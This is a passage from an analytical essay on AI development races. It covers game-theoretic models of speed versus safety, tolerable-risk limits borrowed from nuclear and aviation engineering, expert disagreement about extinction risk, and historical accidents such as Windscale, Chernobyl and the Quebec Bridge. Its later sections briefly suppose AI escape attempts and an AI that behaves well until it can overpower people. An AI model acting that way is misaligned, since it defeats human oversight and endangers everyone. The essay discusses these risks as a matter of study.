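In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than everyone else can cause a catastrophe whether or not it would have won the contest. "Dead is dead", as he puts it, no matter how many others die. So the main downside of recklessness doesn't shrink as the number of players grows, but the benefit does, because a slight edge is less likely to beat many opponents than one.

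Neither result holds in every case. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Under those conditions, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete. Polborn's result assumes that the prize is worth no more than avoiding the catastrophe.

Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms raises the share that goes into speed rather than safety. Once there are enough firms, they race even though reaching AGI would on average make them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would also hit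 firms that had stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety changes sign at the same number of firms. With only a few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm has room to spend on both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could then make AGI less safe. The models therefore don't support a general rule on whether governments should merge AI companies or break them up. In a race between the United States and China, the two governments can do little to change the number of rivals.

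### A shared cost and a repeated race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a simpler set-up. Two countries develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to finish gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Any acceleration lowers each country's payoff by *c*.

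A country that accelerates against a rival at the baseline pace therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 30% for *x*, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If *c* is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is above 16, mutual care is stable.

Against a rival that has already accelerated, the gain from accelerating is still 16 and the extra cost is zero, because both countries bear *c* anyway, so staying at the baseline pace is never the better choice. This result depends on the same assumption that a second builder adds nothing to the shared cost, which Abraham and colleagues list among their model's limitations. If a second country's acceleration added more than 16 to that cost, staying at the baseline pace would be the better choice even against a rival that had accelerated.

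They also consider a race that lasts many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that nobody reaches AGI, in which case the countries earn something from their less advanced AI. Suppose *c* is 10, so that acceleration is worth a net 6 in a single round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, mutual care is stable as long as it earns a country about 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. At a 50% chance, the required advantage rises to 6. Mutual care that is stable while AGI seems distant could therefore break down as AGI gets closer.

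Companies could earn more from being careful in the meantime if customers pay for it. Rinehart (2026), in *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. If he is right, careful companies may do well in every round before AGI arrives. But these incentives wouldn't extend to Dafoe's residual, the faults that buyers don't notice.

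If each country can detect when the other accelerates, each can threaten to accelerate permanently in response. This threat can sustain mutual care if AGI is far enough away and both gain more from being careful together than from racing together. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that repeated play makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

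### Whether rivals would stay in a bad equilibrium

In the unpublished paper *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety, because they all have better options. They could choose at random who drops out, for example, or enforce an agreement on one part of the problem, such as publishing safety research.

The two-team example from *Racing to the Precipice* shows how much rivals could gain from an agreement. At full enmity, each team wins half the time and the winner's system works half the time, so each team gets 0.25 on average. If they tossed a coin and the loser dropped out, the winner could build with complete safety and each would get 0.5 on average. But once the loser knows the result, it expects nothing from keeping its word, and it could get about 0.54 by building at a safety level of 0.82 while the winner takes full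 precautions. Ord's argument gives rivals a good reason to make an agreement, but they would still need a way to enforce it. An agreement to publish safety research is easier to enforce in one respect, because everyone can see whether the papers appear.

A team can sometimes improve its position without an agreement. Suppose one of the two teams publicly binds itself to complete safety before the other chooses. The other's best response is a safety level of about 0.82. The careful team then wins only a third of the time, but its system always works, so its average payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The overall risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The rival's average payoff rises more, to 0.54, so each team would rather the other went first.

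Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find something similar among firms. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. In the LessWrong model, the rival's best response to a visible commitment not to build is to hold back too when above the threshold, but below it the commitment lets the rival win.

This kind of restraint is unilateral, but it benefits the company by changing what its rival does, so it counts as arms control in Schelling's broad sense. It also has to be hard to reverse, because the rival would have little reason to slow down if the company could then quietly drop its precautions.

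### The assumptions that decide the answer

| Model | What the restrained side does | What sets the danger | Does restraint pay if the rival races? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Doesn't build | The winner's system | Only if doom is certain |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Builds with more precautions | The winner's system | Partly |
| Roussel and colleagues | Builds with complete safety | The winner's system | Yes, if catastrophe is bad enough |
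| Polborn | Builds with tighter limits | The most reckless builder | No |
| Abraham and colleagues | Builds at the baseline pace | Whether anyone accelerates | No |

Restraint benefits a developer facing a racing rival only if it reduces the danger. In the models of Armstrong and Roussel, a careful developer reduces the danger because it sometimes wins the race. In the other three models, it can't reduce the danger because the rival has already created all of it. A developer that abstains can never win, so abstaining reduces the danger only if the developer's own system would have added to it.

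Whether restraint is worthwhile also depends on how much winning is worth. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, disputes that winning would bring a decisive advantage. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the LessWrong threshold is 10%. Halving the value of victory would lower it to about 5%.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concludes by contrast that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. On this view, the LessWrong model is wrong to score mutual restraint as 0, because people who go without superintelligence still grow old and die. If that loss were as large as the gain from victory, the 10% threshold would double to 20%. A leader who hoped to be cured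 of aging might accept more danger than citizens who care about future generations would like.

Haste must also make a real difference to who wins. Each model has its own measure of this (μ, σ, α or *x*), and in all of them a developer gives up less by holding back when speed matters less. Speed matters to the developer that wants three more months, because its rival is six weeks behind and would probably take the lead during the delay. The developer has a selfish reason to wait if it can still do well from second place with a safer product, or if its model could cause a disaster that the rival's model wouldn't. If neither is true, the danger alone gives it no reason to wait, unless waiting makes its rival wait too.

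## How disagreement about the size of the risk changes the incentive

AI developers disagree about how dangerous the technology is, though most race models assume that rivals agree. Informed people put the chance that AI causes human extinction anywhere from below 1% to 50% or more. A developer that thinks the danger is tiny has little reason to wait, however much it wants to survive. Engineers in older industries disagree about risk too, but they often have an agreed limit and an accepted way to check a design against it.

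### Setting a limit and showing that a design meets it

A tolerable failure rate is the highest rate of some accident that people will accept from a technology. Choosing one is partly political and usually starts from risks that people already live with. In 1980 an expert committee advising the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compared reactors with coal, as the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts. The committee used an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It proposed that a nuclear plant producing the same amount should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two. It gave extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people quickly. It also proposed a goal that a reactor's fuel should melt no more than once in 10,000 years of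 operation.

The NRC uses the same figure, one in 10,000 per reactor-year, as its goal for core damage. American practice also includes an objective of one in 100,000 a year for a large early release of radioactive material, according to EPRI, the power industry's research institute.

Aircraft engineers set an accident limit for the whole aircraft, then divide it among the failures that could cause an accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts with a limit of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, each may occur at most once in a billion hours. European rules set that limit for catastrophic failures, as the training company Sassofia (2024) explains, and also require designers to assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely that seems.

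Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so engineers multiply failure rates, as with the cooling pump and its backup. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Accidents later show whether such calculations were roughly right. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five reactor cores in about 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American goal.

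Engineers can also work without an estimate of the risk. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the American aviation regulator's probability rules because too many different events can lead to an evacuation. The regulator asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Until 1975, reactor engineers had no method for calculating the overall risk of an ordinary power reactor, and regulators made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several layers of protection against them.

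Companies sold nuclear reactors, like AI, before anyone could calculate the risk. But early reactor regulators could at least put an upper bound on the harm from an accident. The only upper bound anyone has on the harm from superintelligence is everyone dying.

### Russell's limit for extinction

Russell has suggested that the tolerable chance of extinction from AI is perhaps one in 100 million a year. Like the reactor committee, he reaches his figure by comparison. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in 10 million a year and concludes that extinction should be 10 to 100 times less likely. In Koch's account, the nuclear figure is one in a million, and the extinction figure matches the risk from an asteroid.

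The official American goal for core damage is 100 to 1,000 times looser than the two nuclear figures. But a core can melt without hurting anyone outside the plant, so a large release of radioactive material may be a fairer comparison. The NRC (1998) was studying a guideline of one in a million per reactor-year for such a release.

The limit looks reasonable even without the nuclear comparison. With about eight billion people alive, a one in 100 million chance of extinction each year amounts to an average of 80 deaths a year, fewer than road accidents cause every hour. This ignores everyone not yet born.

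Russell also says that current AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. The executives he quotes gave a single probability rather than an annual rate, so his multiple depends on how many years the risk is spread over. A 10% risk is about 1% a year over a decade, which is a million times his limit, or about 0.1% a year over a century, which is 100,000 times his limit.

Testing could never show that a system met the limit. About 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. By the same rule, people would have to live alongside superintelligence for about 300 million years without a failure. The reactor committee thought it would be hard to show with high confidence that fuel melts much less than once in 10,000 years, because sabotage, earthquakes and other causes can make several things fail together. AI developers have no record of extinctions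 to learn from, and they can't estimate the risk from the failure rates of a model's parts. Stellar Moments adds that malicious users, unlike earthquakes, deliberately look for weaknesses.

Even an estimate of a one in a million chance of extinction each year is 100 times Russell's limit. In practice, the limit would forbid superintelligence until somebody understood the technology well enough to calculate the risk, which is probably what he intends.

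### How far the estimates differ

Without a failure record, people have to rely on judgement. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), one version of the question asked 1,321 of them for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports similar medians for the other versions, including one of 10%.

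The Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question between May 19 and June 10, 2026. Its panel estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the AI experts:

| Progress in AI up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
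| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best people) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are not directly comparable with those from the 2023 survey because they leave out a future in which people lose control but mostly survive, and they include disasters that fall far short of extinction. They still suggest that two people's estimates of the danger this century can differ fivefold just because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

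AI experts also tend to worry more than superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*.

Forecasting records so far give little reason to prefer one group's risk estimates over the other's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International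 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. This is a reason to distrust a confident forecast of slow progress, but it doesn't show that fast progress ends in disaster.

Small estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. A 5% risk would justify stopping almost any project, while one in 15 million is close to a risk that Russell would accept.

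The people who run AI companies also disagree about the size of the risk. When Amodei was asked in 2025 for the probability that AI destroys humanity, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include much besides extinction (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI* attributes 10% to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but Axios quotes him only as saying that the underlying risk is "pretty high". OpenAI's Sam Altman called the odds "very low" in July 2026 and refused to give even a range (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) only that the chance is "not zero".

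Some of their researchers are more alarmed. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher figures, including about 50%, with no stated deadline, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

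*AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) compares Hubinger's remark to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Others object to the number itself. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argues that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them.

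The 10% figure here is a degree of belief, not a measured rate like a pump's failure rate. But developers still have to decide whether to release a powerful model, even without a figure. A developer that releases one is acting as if the risk is acceptably low, and refusing to state a figure makes that judgement harder to examine.

### What a tenfold disagreement does to a race

These beliefs matter a lot in the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues. Their 15% risk from racing is higher than the 5% median for extinction because they also count disasters such as a permanent loss of control. They leave rivals with different beliefs to future work, but the effect of such differences is easy to work out from their formulas.

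Take the earlier case of two equally capable states, where a safe defeat is worth nothing and racing against a careful rival gives odds of about 4.5 to 1 of winning. Hold that speed gain fixed and change only the believed risk, *q*. Against a racing rival, careful building then pays if catastrophe is more than

1.74(1 − *q*)/*q* − 1

times as bad as victory is good. The threshold against a careful rival is lower:

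| Believed risk from racing | Threshold if the rival is careful | Threshold if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 1.5% | 25 | 113 |

Cutting the believed risk from 15% to 1.5% therefore raises the last threshold from 8.9 to about 113. At 1.5%, building carefully while a rival races still lowers a state's chance of a safe victory by about 31 percentage points, but lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.3 points.

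Suppose both states think catastrophe would be 10 times as bad as victory is good, but one estimates the risk at 15% and the other at 1.5%. The worried state builds carefully whatever its rival does. The confident state races whatever its rival does, and wins 82% of the time. The worried state therefore puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 12%, while the confident state puts it at 1.2%. Both states have the same values, and better inspections wouldn't help, because the confident state wouldn't want an agreement to be careful even if its rival were certain to keep it.

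The table holds the speed gain fixed because it describes two states that cut the same corners but disagree about how dangerous that is. Roussel and colleagues tie speed to risk, so a state that actually ran only a 1.5% risk would be cutting fewer corners and gaining much less speed, and the last threshold would fall to about 4.3.

The disagreement also matters less to anyone who thinks extinction would be thousands of times worse than victory would be good, because they should build carefully even if the risk is 1.5%.

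### Why the least worried builder can set the pace

When any of several builders can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic of them. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if everyone is honest, well informed and trying to do what is best for the world.

Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If only one developer could build it, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10%. If all five could build it and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would release it would be 41%. If release required a majority of the five to judge the model safe, the chance would be below 1%.

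A majority rule helps less if the developers read the same papers and use the same tests, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. Under a stricter rule that let any one developer block a release, the most pessimistic developer could stop a model that was safe.

In Polborn's model, the least careful builder has the same influence for a different reason. The player who most values winning sets everyone's level of care, because the others gain no safety by being stricter. Polborn's players agree about the danger, but a player who thought it smaller would have much the same effect as one who valued winning more. His two-player formula can be extended to a player who values victory a tenth as much as survival and thinks loosening the limits is only a tenth as dangerous as its rival believes. That player would loosen them as far as one who shared the rival's estimate but valued victory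 1.8 times as much as survival.

However, developers who are more worried about the risk can also race. TechSpot quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that the company understands the stakes but believes "no one else will act responsibly". A developer that expects a 10% risk from its own system and 20% from its rival's has a safety reason to build it first. If the rival believes the reverse, both will race. Developers could therefore agree that AI is very dangerous and still speed up, because each thinks it is more careful than the others.

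### When engineers disagree about the odds

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found a similar gap inside NASA. He wrote in an appendix to the commission's report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for over 270 years and expected to lose only one. It lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

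On a flight before the Challenger accident, hot gas eroded a rubber seal to a third of the depth at which such seals failed in tests. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman disagreed and compared the seal to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry without cracking. Such a design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. NASA's managers had taken a run of safe returns as evidence that the erosion was acceptable, and an AI developer can make the same mistake if its model often misbehaves without doing much harm.

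NASA had flight records, test data and a good theory of materials, and its staff still disagreed about the risk by a factor of 1,000. Established engineering doesn't prevent this kind of disagreement, but the records let an outsider, Feynman, work out who was probably right. He cited a review of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24.

The physicists of the Manhattan Project had no such record when they asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton reportedly said that he would stop the project if the chance was more than about three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. The story dates to a 1959 magazine interview. The 1946 Los Alamos report on the question gave no such probability, but according to its calculations, burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it. Hans Bethe was convinced there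 was no danger. According to Polborn, Enrico Fermi joked on the way to the first test that ignition would take a miracle, which he gave about a 10% chance.

Polborn calls the precise figure "pure fantasy" because a given model of the explosion either predicts ignition or doesn't, and the uncertainty is about whether the model is right. Bomb designers sometimes used the wrong model. A 1954 hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, was two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated because they had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as nearly inert.

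The chance that a model is wrong can easily matter more than the risk it calculates. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at three in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it leaves out something essential and the risk is really 10%. The total risk is then about 103 in a million, more than 30 times the calculated figure. Any claim that AI meets Russell's limit would need an argument with almost no chance of a serious mistake.

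In both cases, those who judged the risk acceptable could have been acting partly on other motives, such as keeping to a launch schedule or winning a war. The Titan submersible is harder to explain that way, because Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, bore as much of the physical risk as anyone. He and four others died in June 2023 when the submersible's carbon-fibre hull imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic.

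In its 2025 report, the US Coast Guard blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and called the deaths preventable. Submersible experts had warned the company in 2018 about its experimental approach. After a dive in 2022 ended with a loud bang, sensors on the hull showed that its behaviour had changed, but the company kept using it.

Rush presumably didn't want to die, so his case is strong evidence against the idea that builders will take enough care as long as they share the danger. They also have to believe that they are in danger, and an optimist can sincerely believe otherwise.

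### What could narrow the disagreement

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It could show exactly where two people disagree about the risk. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance that AI becomes able to take over. One thinks such a system would try to take over and succeed 30% of the time, which makes the total risk 15%. The other thinks 3%, which makes it 1.5%. Since they already agree about AI's capabilities, they could stop debating those and look for evidence about motives and safeguards.

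Writing the argument down doesn't guarantee agreement. The 2022 tournament was partly a test of whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and a roughly eightfold gap on extinction from AI remained at the end. A safety case can also be as wrong as the lithium calculation, especially if its writers want to release the product.

Incident data could do more to settle the disagreement if people say in advance what they expect. Suppose those who think AI is very dangerous give an 80% chance to a certain kind of escape attempt within three years, and those who think it is fairly safe give 20%. Someone who was 10% confident in the first view should raise that to about 31% if the attempt happens and lower it to about 3% if it doesn't. Without such predictions, both sides can treat the same attempt as confirmation, one because it happened and the other because somebody stopped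 it.

Stronger evidence may come from incidents that do serious harm. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The forecasters disagreed about whether such events would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Incident data are also most useful for understanding failures that grow gradually, and least useful for anticipating an AI that behaves well until it can overpower people.

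Outside reviewers can help because they don't lose a launch date or a sale by finding a fault. They also weaken the unilateralist's curse if a release needs their agreement as well as the developer's. But their advice has to influence decisions, since OceanGate received outside warnings years before the Titan was lost. Reviewers of AI systems also can't check a developer's risk estimate against a record like the 2,900 rockets Feynman cited, so for now a review may only add another opinion about the size of the risk.

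Some decisions don't require people to agree on the size of the risk. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost the developer $5 billion and was worth $2 billion to it and $102 billion to the world. If a sceptic is right that the risk is a tenth as large, the delay is worth $0.2 billion to the developer and $10.2 billion to the world. On either estimate, the developer does better by releasing without the delay, even though the world would be better off if the developer waited.

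## Whether builders of reactors, aircraft and cars chose safety without being made to

If builders want safety for its own sake, as the engineering framing holds, those who made reactors, aircraft and cars should have put in containment, margins and backups before anyone forced them to. Some did, but more often they took care over what the product needed to run and skimped on protection against rare accidents until one happened or a regulator stepped in.

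### The Windscale filters

After the United States ended wartime nuclear cooperation in 1946, Britain built two reactors, known as piles, at Windscale on the Cumbrian coast to make plutonium for its own bomb. Safety influenced the design from the start. According to *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025), the government chose air cooling over water because a loss of water might have meant clearing more land than Britain could spare. The air passed through the hot core and out of a chimney about 400 feet tall, so smoke from a burning core would leave the same way.

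In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell research centre, calculated what such a fire would release. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly, because two tons of air went up the chimney every second and nobody could filter that. Price's warning reached Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, who returned from a trip to America convinced that the piles needed filters. The chimneys were well advanced by then, so the builders had to put the filters at the top, and sceptics called them "Cockcroft's follies".

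The programme was also rushed. According to Lowry (2017), managers decided in 1950 that metal in the core of Pile 1 was absorbing too many neutrons. There wasn't time to send the fuel cartridges back to the workshop, so staff trimmed their metal fins on site.

Pile 1 caught fire in October 1957. Neutrons knock atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy, and the operators had to release this energy periodically by heating the core. The designers hadn't known about the effect, so the pile lacked suitable instruments for the procedure, and the written guidance was less than 100 words long. The official inquiry concluded that the operators had applied a second heating too soon and too quickly.

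Hampshire credits the filters with preventing a much worse disaster, although two large releases of radioactive material still got past them. Officials banned milk from an area of about 500 square kilometres. So the builders added a safeguard that no law required, but only because a very senior scientist insisted on it, and too late to build it in properly.

The government was less keen for people to learn what had gone wrong. Davies (2017) explains in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* that the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, feared the inquiry's report would spoil his talks with the United States about renewing nuclear cooperation. The report stayed classified until 1988. The public got a milder version that partly blamed the operators, although the official historian Lorna Arnold later concluded that an accident had become inevitable. Britain did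 create a nuclear inspectorate as a direct result of the fire.

### Known faults at Chernobyl

The Soviet Union's RBMK reactors had only partial containment. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes separate enclosures around different parts of the plant. The enclosure around the core could withstand the steam from two burst fuel channels out of roughly 1,700. If more burst at once, the pressure could lift the reactor's 2,000-tonne lid and tear open the remaining channels.

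The control rods, which slowed the reaction by absorbing neutrons, had a fault too. Each had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part, and when the rod was fully out, there was 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water aside. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

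In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the control rods of an RBMK reactor could briefly increase its power. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and said he would change the design, but he didn't. He also recommended limits on how far operators could withdraw the rods, but nobody imposed them. According to the IAEA, many people apparently thought that the dangerous conditions would never occur. They occurred at Chernobyl in April 1986, and an emergency shutdown probably helped to destroy the reactor.

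Nikolai Steinberg, who led the Soviet regulator's later investigation, told Nuclear Engineering International that economics always took priority over safety. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear power so that it could export more oil and gas. Its factories could easily make RBMK parts but couldn't mass-produce the heavy steel vessels that its pressurised water reactors needed. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, notes that experts had recommended the pressurised water design for Chernobyl. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, IAEA analysts thought that full containment would also have been hugely expensive but would have greatly reduced the release.

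A builder can leave out containment and still have a working reactor, so the lack of containment is roughly what the externality argument predicts. The control rods are a harder case for the engineering framing. The fault in the rods threatened the reactor itself, and the Soviet state owned the reactor, employed its designers and governed the people living nearby. The state still left the fault alone for three years, then began safety upgrades within weeks of the Chernobyl explosion. Engineers later added neutron absorbers, enriched the fuel further and sped up the shutdown system.

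The Soviet ministry had no rival power company pressing it when it left the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods unfixed. Production targets, secrecy and wishful thinking were enough. A treaty with the United States to build reactors more slowly wouldn't have fixed the rods. A strong regulator might have, but the IAEA's advisers concluded that the Soviet one was unable to counter the pressure for production.

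Soviet officials then made the accident harder to learn from. At a conference in Vienna in August 1986, they put nearly all the blame on the operators and claimed they had broken a rule against running the reactor below 700 megawatts, though no such rule existed. Steinberg says that scientists at the Kurchatov Institute, which prepared the Vienna presentation, had already reviewed 13 explanations and kept only the one involving the control rods. When his own team investigated, the institutes responsible for the reactor refused to share their data, and he had to find it among the evidence from the criminal case. In 1992 the IAEA's advisers shifted much of the blame to the design, though they still thought the operators had made very bad decisions.

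### Containment and limited liability in America

American power companies had less choice, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *10 CFR 50 App A* requires an "essentially leak-tight barrier" around a reactor. When about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside.

The first American containment, however, came before that rule. In 1950 an advisory committee proposed that nobody should live within *R* miles of a reactor, where

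*R* = 0.01√*P*

and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. For a modern reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat, *R* is about 17 miles, which would mean clearing some 940 square miles. General Electric's Knolls laboratory wanted to test a submarine reactor near Schenectady, New York, and got round the problem by enclosing it in a steel sphere 225 feet across. Nobody had ordered it to use a sphere, but the sphere was worth paying for because the government would otherwise have kept the reactor far from town. Windscale's designers had faced a similar shortage of land and chosen a reactor that blew its cooling air into the sky.

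Manufacturers and power companies were also unwilling to bear the full cost of an accident. In 1957 a government study estimated that the worst case could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million, less than 1% of the property damage. Companies told Congress they wouldn't build under those conditions, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for an accident to $560 million, of which taxpayers would provide $500 million.

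If companies had been sure their reactors were safe, they would have expected unlimited liability to cost them little. Their reluctance to accept it suggests that liability does make builders think about rare disasters, as Russell hopes it will for AI. But it also threatened to stop the industry altogether, so the government removed most of the liability and relied on licences and inspections instead.

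Congress later gave the companies a stronger reason to watch each other. Since 1975 every reactor owner has had to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the private insurance covers, and each reactor's share can now exceed $150 million. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and circulates reports of incidents. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*. The institute is probably the nuclear industry's best example of self-interest producing safety. Everyone could see the accident, it destroyed an expensive reactor, and the companies knew that another one could ruin them all.

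The containment rule has limits, too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that some of the smaller American containment buildings would probably rupture if the core melted. In *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons*, the Union of Concerned Scientists criticises the regulator for issuing a construction permit in March 2026 for TerraPower's Natrium reactor, which the group says has no containment structure. Natrium's supporters argue that it doesn't need a conventional one because its sodium coolant is at low pressure. They may be right, but the dispute shows that a builder with a choice won't necessarily want containment.

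### The Quebec Bridge

Bridges should suit the engineering framing better, since a bridge has to stand to be useful. The builders of the Quebec Bridge wanted it to stand, but its unfinished southern half fell into the St Lawrence River on 29 August 1907 and killed 75 workers.

The engineers had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet but kept using estimates of its weight that were too low. By the time someone noticed, the manufacturer had made much of the steel. Theodore Cooper, the eminent consulting engineer in charge, judged the extra stress tolerable, since the alternative was more or less starting again. Years earlier, he had persuaded the Canadian government not to have its own engineer check his decisions.

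In August 1907 staff found that some of the big compression members were bending. The bend in one grew from about three quarters of an inch to two and a quarter inches. This was the danger in Russell's example of the steel beam under heavy compression. Cooper telegraphed from New York to the contractor's office in Pennsylvania to add no more load, but nobody stopped work in Quebec, and the bridge collapsed that afternoon.

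The royal commission that investigated blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the contractor's chief designer. It also found that engineers didn't understand large steel columns well enough to build such a span economically, though it thought they could have built a safe one with much more metal. AI developers also lack theory and might likewise allow a larger margin of safety, but they would need to know what in an AI system corresponds to the extra metal.

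The government took over the project and built a much heavier bridge. Its central span fell during lifting in 1916, killing 13 more people, and the bridge opened in 1917. Canadian provinces began licensing engineers in 1920 for several reasons, including the collapse.

Codes and licences instruct ignorant or dishonest engineers, but they also keep careful firms from losing work to less careful ones. Suppose two firms bid for a bridge, and one proposes 20% more steel because it worries about a rare flood. Without a code, the buyer may well choose the cheaper bid. If a code makes both firms design for the flood, the careful one no longer loses the contract for being careful. A modern bridge engineer can ignore what competitors do partly because the law holds them all to the same standard. Liability has a similar effect, since both firms know that a court can trace a collapse to its designer.

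### Boeing's 737 MAX

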